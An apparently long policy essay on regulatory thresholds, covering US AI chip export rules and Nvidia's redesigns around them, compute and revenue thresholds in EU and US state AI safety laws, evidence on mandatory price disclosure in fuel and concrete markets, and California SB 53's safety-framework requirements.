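A manufacturer can redesign a chip to fit a threshold more easily than a firm can change its size. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied only to chips that met two conditions:

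- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation
- a connection to other chips that carries at least 600 gigabytes per second.

Companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, so a slow connection between chips makes them less useful for training. The second condition also exempted fast video game chips, which are seldom used in large groups.

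Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connection runs at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection of only 400 gigabytes per second. *The governance misspecification problem*, a LawAI paper on rules whose measurements stop matching their purpose, notes that Nvidia modified its stronger H100 in the same way and called the new version the H800. The slower connection did not greatly limit the H800, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model, published in December 2024.

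In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of *performance density*, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that manufacturers could not avoid the rule by splitting the same power across several smaller chips. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 5.92. If Nvidia had cut the A800 in half, each half would have scored 2,496, but its density would still have been about 6.0, so the rule would have covered it.

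Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would "control it the very next day". Nvidia designed another chip anyway, the H20.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 312 | 312 | 148 |
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Connection, gigabytes per second | 600 | 400 | 900 |
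| Area, square millimetres | 826 | 826 | 814 |
| Performance density | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.9 |
| Did the 2022 rule cover it? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the 2023 rule cover it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The 2023 rule had a second, lighter tier, which started at a score of 2,400 for chips as dense as the H20. The H20 scored 32 points below that. It had less than half the A100's processing power, but its memory was faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model is answering questions, and neither version of the rule covered it.

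In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to grant licences. In January 2026 the department added two thresholds, under which it would consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory moves less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The new rule covers memory speed, which the H20's designers had exploited, but it also makes a chip with almost seven times the H20's processing power eligible for case-by-case review.

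Removing the connection test was enough to bring the A800 under the rule, without any change to the required score. But the test did not reverse the rule's effect, since nothing suggests that the 2022 version left Chinese companies with more computing power than they would have had without any rule.

### The thresholds in AI safety laws

AI safety laws mostly set thresholds by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a typical language model, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

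The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings the heaviest duties. The laws in California, New York and Illinois set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. CSIS traces the high American threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked. That order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general one. The state laws have no such provision, so a specialised biology model could fall well below their threshold.

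Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

In all three states, the $500 million revenue threshold for large frontier developers applies to the previous calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid it by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

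New York's law originally had no revenue threshold. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment that she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the cost condition with California's revenue threshold. Some later summaries still list the $100 million condition, including the July briefing on the Illinois law by Levi and colleagues.

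Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

### Two developers under each rule

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell their models in Europe and in all three states. Alder has $400 million in annual revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Birch has $50 billion in revenue and trains one with 5 × 10^25.

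| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Heaviest duties | Heaviest duties |
| California, New York and Illinois laws as they now stand | Lighter duties | None |
| New York's law as signed in December 2025 | Heaviest duties | None |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | At least the lighter duties; more if it spends enough on AI | None |

Both companies are above the EU's threshold, although either could try to persuade the Commission that its model does not pose systemic risk. Birch has no obligations under the three states' laws, even though its revenue is a hundred times the amount that would make a frontier developer "large".

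Alder is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a short report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit. These lighter duties may also be hard to enforce, because the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only violations by large frontier developers. Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois penalties the same way.

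Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Alder's training then costs about $417 million, which is over the $100 million line in New York's earlier version, so Alder would have had the heaviest duties. Birch's training costs about $69 million, which is under that line, and it also uses fewer than 10^26 operations.

But the cost condition would have weakened quickly. At the same prices, training a model with just over 10^26 operations costs $139 million. *The governance misspecification problem* notes that the computing power a given sum buys has historically doubled about every two years. At that rate, the same model would cost less than $100 million after about a year, and the law would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable. New York's amendment removed this problem, but it also relieved companies like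 Alder of the heaviest duties.

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer is large if, over the past three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. Alder easily passes the revenue test, so whether it is large depends on its spending, which would reach $1 billion after two and a half training runs like this one. If it were large, it would need a safety framework and an annual audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier federal draft, from June, had a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers.

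If Birch licenses Alder's model instead of training its own, it takes on a developer's duties in the EU only if its modifications use more than a third of the original training compute. Alder's model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so the threshold is 10^26, and Birch could use 5 × 10^25 without taking on those duties. If the original had taken 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24. The rule therefore allows thirty times as much modification of the larger model before those duties apply, though the larger model is probably the more dangerous one.

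The American position is less clear. All three states count the computing power used in later fine-tuning towards a model's total, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are covered. But New York defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which seems to exclude Birch.

### Would AI developers bunch?

The revenue threshold probably won't hold many companies back. A French firm gave up very little by stopping at 49 employees to avoid the rules that apply at 50. If passing $500 million in revenue raised an AI company's compliance costs by a hypothetical $10 million a year, staying below the threshold would make sense only if the company expected to grow very slowly. A company that doubles its revenue every year would recover the cost within weeks.

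Training compute is easier to adjust. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could use 5 percent less and avoid every duty in the state laws, with hardly any effect on the model. The leading developers want far more compute than that, so the companies bunching just below the threshold would mostly be those slightly behind the leaders. If there are 200 models above the threshold by 2030, there could also be many just below it.

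A developer can also get a favourable compute figure by choosing what to count. It usually knows how much compute it used for training, but outsiders have to estimate this from the size of the model and its training data, which many companies keep secret. A company that puts its total at 9.8 × 10^25 operations need not file anything, so outsiders could be unable to tell whether it is exempt or breaking the rule, as with the missing bias audits in New York. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies with audited accounts.

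### When training compute stops tracking risk

Lawmakers use the number of operations in training as a proxy for danger because models trained with more operations have usually been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. *The governance misspecification problem* compares such a threshold to a speed limit of 55, which is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. This kind of rule is useful as long as the quantity it measures rises with the danger.

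Better methods weaken the connection between training compute and capability. DeepSeek reports that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta had used 3.8 × 10^25, more than ten times as many, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which did worse than V3 on most of DeepSeek's tests. V3 became the basis for R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. V3's training compute was below even the EU's threshold and about one-thirtieth of the American one.

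A company's newer model can also be more capable than its older one despite using less computing power in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less of it to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its less capable predecessor. OpenAI had focused more on the later stages of training. In their proposal for AI audits, Brundage and colleagues cite early rules based on "pre-training", the first and formerly dominant stage, as an example of how a measure can go wrong. The state laws avoid this particular mistake by also counting the computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

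A second route under the threshold is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can take very little computing power. The researchers trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model, which raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 27 to 50 percent. Training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at the chips' top speed, that is about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, a four-millionth of the American threshold. Including the open model's original training, the total was about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, still well under the threshold.

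New York's original law treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill defines distillation broadly enough to include training on another model's output. But the law's duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so a start-up that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have remained outside the law. The clause would mainly have covered smaller models that big developers distilled from their own, and the March amendment removed it.

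The EU's guidelines close a small part of the gap by counting the computing power that a developer uses to generate artificial training data. But generating 1,000 answers, or even a million, takes very little computing power. The answers are valuable because of the training of the stronger model that produced them, and that training does not count towards the student model's total.

The third route is to use more computing power when the model is answering. In the s1 study, making the model reason for longer raised its score again, from 50 to 57 percent, without any further training. Repeated attempts can help even more when someone can recognise a right answer. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. None of this extra computing counts towards the threshold, so Birch's customers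 could get much more out of its model without bringing Birch under any state law.

Training compute still has some use as a measure despite these results. The s1 tests covered mathematics and science questions, not weapons or cyberattacks. A company that relies on distillation will usually trail the leaders because it needs a stronger model to copy. Large developers can also combine better methods and longer reasoning with more training, which keeps the biggest models among the most capable. Compute thresholds are probably still good at identifying the leading developers, but they are becoming less reliable as evidence that other developers' models are safe.

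That becomes a serious problem if a threshold persuades people to ignore the models below it. A law could also increase risk by leading a developer to switch from a large, closely watched model to a smaller, unchecked one that is nearly as dangerous. Mexico City's driving ban may have had a similar effect by leading drivers to use older cars. No one has measured whether AI developers respond this way.

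### What else a threshold could measure

In their report for Governor Newsom, Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by whether they measure the developer, the resources used to build the model (including training compute), the model's abilities or its impact. They suggest judging a measure by how early a developer can know it, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute does well on the first test because a developer can estimate it before training begins and prepare to comply. But they conclude that it should not be used alone and works best as a first filter that takes little effort and finds companies that deserve a closer look.

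The argument for a revenue threshold is that safety paperwork is a greater burden for a small company, and that a company with $500 million in revenue can afford it. But revenue doesn't measure danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale would have no revenue, and the state laws count only revenue from the previous calendar year. Bommasani and colleagues warned against general measures of company size partly for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. They also worried that such measures would cover huge firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. California avoided that by applying its revenue threshold only to companies already past the compute threshold, but as a result it misses companies like Alder.

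Capability thresholds come closest to what lawmakers care about. For example, a law could apply to any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, however much computing power it took to train. This would cover distilled models and narrow scientific ones. But it would come too late for some purposes, such as deciding how to guard a model during training, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers might also disagree with regulators about which tests to trust, or test a model carelessly in the hope of a low score.

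Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so the definition updates automatically as the field advances. But they acknowledge that the number of systems it covers could change sharply if progress slowed or sped up, and that a specialised system could be dangerous while scoring poorly on general tests.

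Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, would mostly avoid technical thresholds. They argue that measures such as computing power and model size are attractive because they are easy to define, but are often poor proxies for the harms that different applications cause. They would rather regulate how people use AI and its effects. This makes sense for hiring or lending, but it helps less with model theft or a loss of control inside the developer's company, because the harm can begin before any customer has used the model.

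A fourth approach applies the rules to the whole company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and propose triggers such as a developer's total spending on AI research. Many of the risks depend on things a company does across all its models, such as how it protects them from theft and uses them internally, so it can be artificial to regulate some models and not others. A company would also struggle to get under a spending threshold without falling behind its competitors, whichever mix of training, distillation and reasoning turns out to work best.

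The FRONTIER Act partly adopts this idea. Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter of the bill, argued in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to large AI investments would spare start-ups. But the bill covers only developers with a model above 10^26 operations, so Birch would be exempt even if it spent $20 billion a year on AI. The bill also counts spending on security and safety evaluation towards its $1 billion threshold, so a developer that had spent $995 million would cross it by buying $5 million of safety tests. Congress could remove this incentive to avoid safety spending by excluding such spending from the total.

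How a law combines its tests may matter as much as which ones it picks. The American rules mostly join them with "and", so a company escapes the heaviest duties by failing any one test, and each added test reduces the number of companies covered. The EU comes closer to "or", which requires a developer to stay below every threshold to avoid the duties. A model above 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as test results, the size of its training data or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users.

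Using "or" covers more companies that pose little risk and leaves developers less certain whether the law applies to them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a compute threshold that developers can calculate in advance, and also cover companies that spend heavily on AI or whose models show dangerous abilities in tests. Birch would then be covered because of its spending, and a distilled model could be covered because of its abilities. A company below the compute threshold that met neither of the other conditions would still be exempt.

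### Who may move the line

The United States has regulated computers by their speed before. *The governance misspecification problem* describes how, in 1991, export rules defined a supercomputer as a computer that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the government raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more changes, 85,000 million in 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then the threshold had largely lost its purpose, because buyers could link many ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

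Raising the threshold stopped it from covering harmless machines but could not address clusters. AI laws face both problems at once. As computing power gets cheaper, more ordinary models will exceed 10^26 operations, while better methods will make models below that threshold more dangerous. No single threshold can fix both problems, so someone needs the power to change what the law measures as well as the threshold itself.

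In California, only the legislature can change the definition of a covered developer under SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, but lawmakers removed this provision. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology must instead recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them. The department has to consider how early a company can tell whether it is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer, two of the tests that Bommasani and colleagues proposed.

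New York's new office can adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting requirements, but the statute sets the thresholds. From 2028, the office's annual report must include any updates it recommends. The Illinois General Assembly requires a similar report from 2029. In the EU, the Commission can amend the compute threshold itself, and a panel of scientists can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold.

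The FRONTIER Act's July text would let a federal official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to set them to cover the developers who pose catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms made models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, covering their developers would require a lower threshold, which the official could not set. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase was warranted.

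There are reasons to limit an official's discretion. Companies need to know before they start training whether a law will apply to them, and an agency that could lower a threshold at will might bring hundreds of small developers under the law. Notice periods can address much of these concerns. The FRONTIER Act already delays any change by at least 180 days, and Congress could apply the same delay to a reduction.

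The Commerce Department closed the gap in its chip rule within about a year because it could rewrite the rule itself. The same freedom also makes policy less stable, since it let the government restrict the H20 chip and then permit it within a few months. A state legislature would probably be steadier but slower, and new generations of AI models now arrive more often than most legislatures revise a law.

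## Mandatory price disclosure: who uses the information

The AI laws mostly require developers above their thresholds to disclose information, such as a safety framework. In other industries, governments have required companies to disclose something simpler, their prices, and economists have measured the results. Unlike the audit and driving studies, the price studies establish a reversal. Mandatory disclosure lowered prices in some markets and raised them in others, probably depending on whether buyers or competing sellers used the information more.

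### Two stations and a hundred drivers

Suppose two petrol stations together serve 100 drivers a day, and each driver buys one litre. A station's *margin* is what it keeps from each litre after paying for fuel and tax. Drivers refuse to pay a price that gives the station a margin above 10 cents. Twenty drivers compare the two prices and go to the cheaper station. The other eighty stop at whichever station they pass, forty at each.

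If both stations earn a margin of 10 cents a litre, each sells 50 litres and earns 500 cents a day. A station that charges slightly less wins all 20 drivers who compare prices, so it sells 60 litres and earns almost 600 cents. The other station then undercuts it. They stop when the margin reaches about 6.7 cents, because selling 60 litres at that margin earns no more than selling 40 litres at 10 cents to drivers who don't compare prices.

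*Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) applies a standard model of this kind to German petrol stations. In the model, stations vary their prices unpredictably between the two limits. With the numbers above, drivers pay an average margin of 8 cents. If the government publishes prices and 50 drivers start to compare them, undercutting stays profitable until the margin falls to 3.3 cents, and the average margin drivers pay falls to 5 cents.

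The stations can use the published prices too. Suppose both settle on 10 cents without discussing it, each expecting that a cut would start a price war. When twenty drivers compare prices, a station that cuts its price earns almost 100 cents a day extra until its rival notices. The price war then costs it 100 cents a day. If the rival takes 30 days to notice and the war lasts 20 days, the station gains about 3,000 cents and loses 2,000, so the cut is worthwhile. If the rival sees the cut in a public database the next day, the station gains almost 100 cents and loses 2,000, so it keeps its price at 10 cents.

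| Drivers who compare prices | Average margin if rivals notice a cut after 30 days | Average margin if rivals notice a cut the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 8 cents | 10 cents |
| 50 of 100 | 5 cents | 10 cents |

The average margin falls from 8 cents to 5 if only drivers use the disclosed prices, or rises to 10 if only stations do. If both groups use them, the stations benefit in this example, because drivers comparing prices more increases the gain from a secret cut and the loss from a price war by the same proportion. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco 2019) has a more detailed model, in which stations also differ in location and quality. In that model, the price that stations can sustain rises as they notice cuts sooner and falls as more drivers become informed, so the result depends on which group responds more.

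### Higher prices in Denmark and Chile

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish what individual plants charged for ready-mixed concrete. A lorry can carry wet concrete for only about two hours, so a builder can usually choose from fewer than five plants. The plants posted official list prices but gave large confidential discounts. Officials hoped builders would find better deals if they could see what each plant really charged.

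The authority collected invoices from 18 plants and published each plant's list, average and lowest prices about once a quarter. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, report that average prices rose by 19 percent between January and October 1994, while consumer prices rose by about 2 percent. The first figures came out on 8 April. Between April and July, four plants around Aarhus raised their prices by 20 to 25 percent. Prices at the four plants had differed from the group's average by up to 30 percent, but that gap shrank to between 2 and 4 percent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

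The form of the data probably made this worse. The figures were about three months old, so builders could learn little from them about current quotes, but each plant could see what discounts its rivals had been giving. A regional average might have given builders a benchmark for bargaining without revealing which plants had cut prices.

Albaek and colleagues had no comparison group. They also had no prices from before January 1994, because the authority refused them access to its older data. They could only try to rule out other causes. Construction was recovering from a recession, but the plants still produced less than in 1991 and had plenty of spare capacity. Cement, their main raw material, became cheaper.

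The regional pattern also suggests coordination. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority published figures for only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where the plants were already too far apart to compete much. In December 1996, the authority stopped publishing the figures after finding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen.

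The evidence from Chile is stronger because it includes a comparison group. From March 2012, Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. The government started with the Santiago region and added the rest of the country in stages until July. Luco could therefore compare stations already on the website with those that had not yet joined. In the six cities he studied, disclosure raised margins by 9 percent on average.

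Luco estimates that disclosure raised margins by about 12 percent in Chile's poorest areas and lowered them by 4 percent in its richest. He also used data from a smartphone app that recorded where people looked up petrol prices. In areas where people searched a lot, more searching went with lower margins, and once he accounted for searching, income no longer clearly mattered. The same law and website therefore seem to have helped drivers in some neighbourhoods and petrol stations in others.

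The link with searching is only a correlation. Petrol prices may affect how much people search, and the app's data did not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals. Many drivers didn't search, which is understandable given the small savings. A driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week and always found the cheapest station nearby would have saved between $8 and $38 a year compared with choosing at random. Luco roughly estimates that the average station made an extra $27,000 in 2013.

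### Lower prices in Germany and Israel

Germany's database of petrol prices opened in September 2013, and apps and websites can use it free of charge. French stations had been reporting their prices to a similar database since 2007, so nothing changed for them in 2013. Montag and colleagues used them as the comparison group and found that disclosure cut German petrol prices by about 2.7 percent and diesel prices by 1.8 percent. Most of the price is tax and crude oil, so the cuts were larger relative to stations' margins. The margin on petrol fell by around 3 cents a litre, compared with a typical margin of about 11 cents.

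German stations learned little from the database because the big oil companies had already been requiring their stations to record nearby competitors' prices several times a day. Drivers had no such system, so they gained most of the new information.

German diesel drivers drove almost twice as far each year as petrol drivers, so they had more reason to look for cheap fuel. Before the disclosure law, they also reported prices to a comparison app 64 percent more often per car. If disclosure works by informing drivers who knew little, it should have reduced petrol prices more than diesel prices, and it did. Differences between sellers can't explain the gap, because the same stations sell both fuels.

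The effect peaked in January 2014, after months of public interest in the new apps, and then settled at between 1 and 2 percent for both fuels. One weakness is that the German prices from before the law come from users of an app. If stations had used the app to report their own low prices, the true fall would be larger than the estimate. *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets* (Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter, 2025) used data up to 2018 and found a reduction of two to three cents a litre for both fuels.

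In Israel, supermarket chains have had to publish the price of every item online since May 2015. For *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, Ater and Rigbi (2019) hired a survey firm to record prices in stores during the year before the law took effect. They compared changes in these prices with changes in four groups of prices whose visibility the law did not affect. These included the chains' own online prices, which anyone could already see, and prices in small grocery shops, which were exempt. Prices in the supermarkets fell by 4 to 5 percent relative to these groups.

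Few Israeli shoppers visited the price comparison websites. Journalists used the data for large surveys of supermarket prices, and discount chains quoted the results in their advertisements. The information therefore reached people who had never looked up a price. Prices fell mainly at the more expensive chains.

The studies of Chile, Germany and Israel together meet the test for a reversal, since each has a comparison group and the effects go in opposite directions. The reason for the difference is less certain, because the markets differed in many ways besides who used the data.

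### How Perth's petrol stations learned to coordinate

Sellers may take years to find a use for public data. Western Australia started a scheme called FuelWatch in January 2001. Petrol stations must send the government their next day's prices by 2 pm each day and charge those prices for 24 hours from 6 am. The government publishes them online at 2:30 pm so that drivers can decide whether to fill up now or wait.

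Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, analysed the daily prices of every station in Perth, the state capital, over about 14 years. Prices there moved in cycles. They jumped, then fell a little each day as stations undercut one another, until margins were so thin that they jumped again. Before 2009, the jumps came on various days of the week and the daily cuts varied in size. BP, which had the largest network, with 22 percent of stations, then led the market to a more profitable pattern:

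1. In April 2009, BP began raising its prices every Wednesday, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. This lasted until August, when Caltex switched to Fridays, and by December a price war had begun.
2. In March 2010, BP raised its prices on a Thursday for a single week. From the following week, Caltex and the two supermarket chains all raised theirs on Thursdays.
3. BP went back to Wednesdays, but at only some of its stations. Rivals could read the new price online and charge the same on Thursday. In at least 90 percent of weeks, each big chain's typical Thursday price matched BP's Wednesday price exactly.
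4. Most of the big chains' stations also began cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. If the Thursday price rose by a cent, the price on every other day rose by a cent too.
5. In some weeks BP skipped the Wednesday signal, apparently to find out whether the others would still move on Thursday. In August 2012 it dropped the signal for good, and the chains continued to raise their prices together.

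FuelWatch's rules made it easier for fuel retailers to coordinate prices. Each retailer set prices once a day and could see all the others' prices, so none could break the pattern unnoticed. BP could also signal price increases from different stations around the city, so that no single station got a reputation for being expensive.

The average margin in Perth was 4.9 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10 cents afterwards. Some of this increase happened all over Australia. Compared with other cities, Perth's margins rose 19 to 64 percent, depending on which years the comparison includes.

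These figures measure the effect of the new pattern, not of FuelWatch, which was already nine years old. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out that the companies spoke to one another in private, but their study shows in unusual detail how sellers can coordinate through published prices alone. An evaluation of FuelWatch in 2005 would have missed this coordination. Drivers had access to the same information as the stations, but only 10 to 15 percent of shoppers used the website on a given day.

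### When disclosure helps buyers

*When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), the published version of the German study, identifies three conditions that help disclosure reduce prices: buyers know little beforehand, there are many sellers, and an information campaign accompanies the law. In Germany, prices fell further when local radio stations began announcing the cheapest places to fill up.

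The first condition follows from how they model the policy. Suppose news of the published prices reaches a random 20 percent of drivers. If 15 percent of drivers already compared prices, the share who compare rises by 17 percentage points, because some of the news reaches drivers who already did. If 30 percent already compared, the share rises by only 14 points. An early version of the Israeli study, *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* (Ater and Rigbi, 2018), fits this prediction, since prices fell less where shoppers probably already searched more, such as at discount chains.

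In a summary of the research, Montag adds that sellers should already be well informed, so that they learn little from the data, and that app developers should have easy access to it. Germany's competition authority listed 44 websites and apps a year after the database opened. Montag thinks that developers faced higher barriers in Chile and Australia. If so, it is not enough that buyers are uninformed, because the new information also has to reach them.

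The condition about the number of sellers may not apply everywhere. German stations with no rival within five kilometres reduced their prices least, as expected. But in Israel, prices fell most at supermarkets that faced weak local competition. This may be because the chains began charging the same price in all their stores, which would have lowered prices where they had been charging more.

A disclosure law can influence who uses the price data, though it can't change how many sellers a market has. *Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes Italian motorway signs that show drivers the prices at the next four stations. Drivers see these prices when they need them, without having to search. Luco reports that a study by Rossi and Chintagunta found that such signs reduced margins by 20 percent.

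But hiding data from sellers can backfire. In Melbourne, five petrol chains subscribed to a private service that showed them one another's prices every 15 to 30 minutes. Coles, one of the five, left the service in 2016 after the competition authority took action. The authority expected more competition, but margins rose by 50 percent, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *High petrol prices aren't just down to the war*.

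Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, attribute this to "strategic ignorance". Once Coles could no longer follow its rivals' prices closely, it was in effect committed to its own, which led to higher margins. The other four chains kept their access, so the case does not show what would happen if all sellers lost the data at once.

### Limits on when prices may rise

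Some governments have tried to make fuel prices easier to follow by restricting when stations may raise them. Since 2011, Austria has let petrol stations raise prices only once a day, though they may cut them at any time. Bernhardt and colleagues found that the rule lowered petrol prices at first, but that later transparency measures cancelled the benefit and eventually led to higher prices. Other studies found no clear effect on average prices.

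Germany introduced a similar rule on 1 April 2026, a month after the start of the Iran War pushed up fuel prices. Stations had been changing their prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight peaks, so drivers struggled to predict when fuel would be cheap. Now stations may raise prices only at noon. The first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the rule increased the margin on petrol by 5 to 6 cents a litre and finds no clear effect on diesel.

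The rule made prices more predictable, and drivers now know that fuel is cheapest in the late morning. But a station that cuts its price too far can't raise it again until the next noon, so it has a reason to start high and cut cautiously. Each station also knows exactly when its rivals will raise their prices, as the chains in Perth did once they had settled on Thursdays. Both explanations are plausible, but the evaluation did not test them separately.

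Jung and colleagues call their results preliminary. They compared the 14 days before the change with the 14 days after it and had no comparison group, because the rule applied to every station in Germany on the same day. They adjusted for Easter, which fell in the first week, and for the war's effect on wholesale prices. Petrol margins had also been fairly steady before they jumped at the start of April, which makes a coincidence less likely. The effect peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, then settled at just under 6, and it may still fade. The law requires an official evaluation after one year.

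Germany also left out part of the Austrian system. Austria publishes prices only for the cheaper half of stations, while Germany publishes every price. The Austrian design shows drivers the prices they are most likely to want and gives stations a reason to compete on price for a place on the list, although the mixed results in Austria suggest that this is not enough to guarantee lower prices.

### Pay transparency

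The effect of publishing pay also depends on who sees it, according to *Is Pay Transparency Good?*, a 2024 review by the economist Zoë Cullen. Most of the recent laws show workers what colleagues in similar jobs earn. These laws have narrowed pay gaps but lowered average pay, because employers who give one worker a rise can expect others to ask for the same, so they bargain harder with each worker. Workers who see what more senior staff earn can become more optimistic about their own prospects and work harder. When people can see what other employers pay, they apply for better-paid jobs and negotiate for more, and employers compete harder on wages.

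## Published AI safety frameworks: enforcing promises a company writes for itself

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it, whereas a price disclosure law makes a company reveal a number that already exists. SB 53 can therefore change what companies promise, as well as who knows about it. A company that expects the state to enforce its promises may decide to promise less.

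### What SB 53 requires

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" ten topics. The topics include how it decides that a model could be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. As in Illinois, the company sets its own standard on each topic, so it could presumably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it seldom uses them.

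The company may redact the framework to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety, much as Illinois allows for audit reports, but it must keep the unredacted version for five years. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part.

A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, without anyone's approval. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public could be reading an outdated framework for up to a month.

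Only the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover breaches of the framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exception, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

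The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Why a larger fine can produce weaker promises

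A strong safety promise earns a company goodwill from customers, employees and politicians. But the company can also be sued for breaking the promise, which gives it a reason to choose wording it can't violate. Whether the goodwill or the legal risk matters more depends on the size of the fine and how freely the company can choose the wording.

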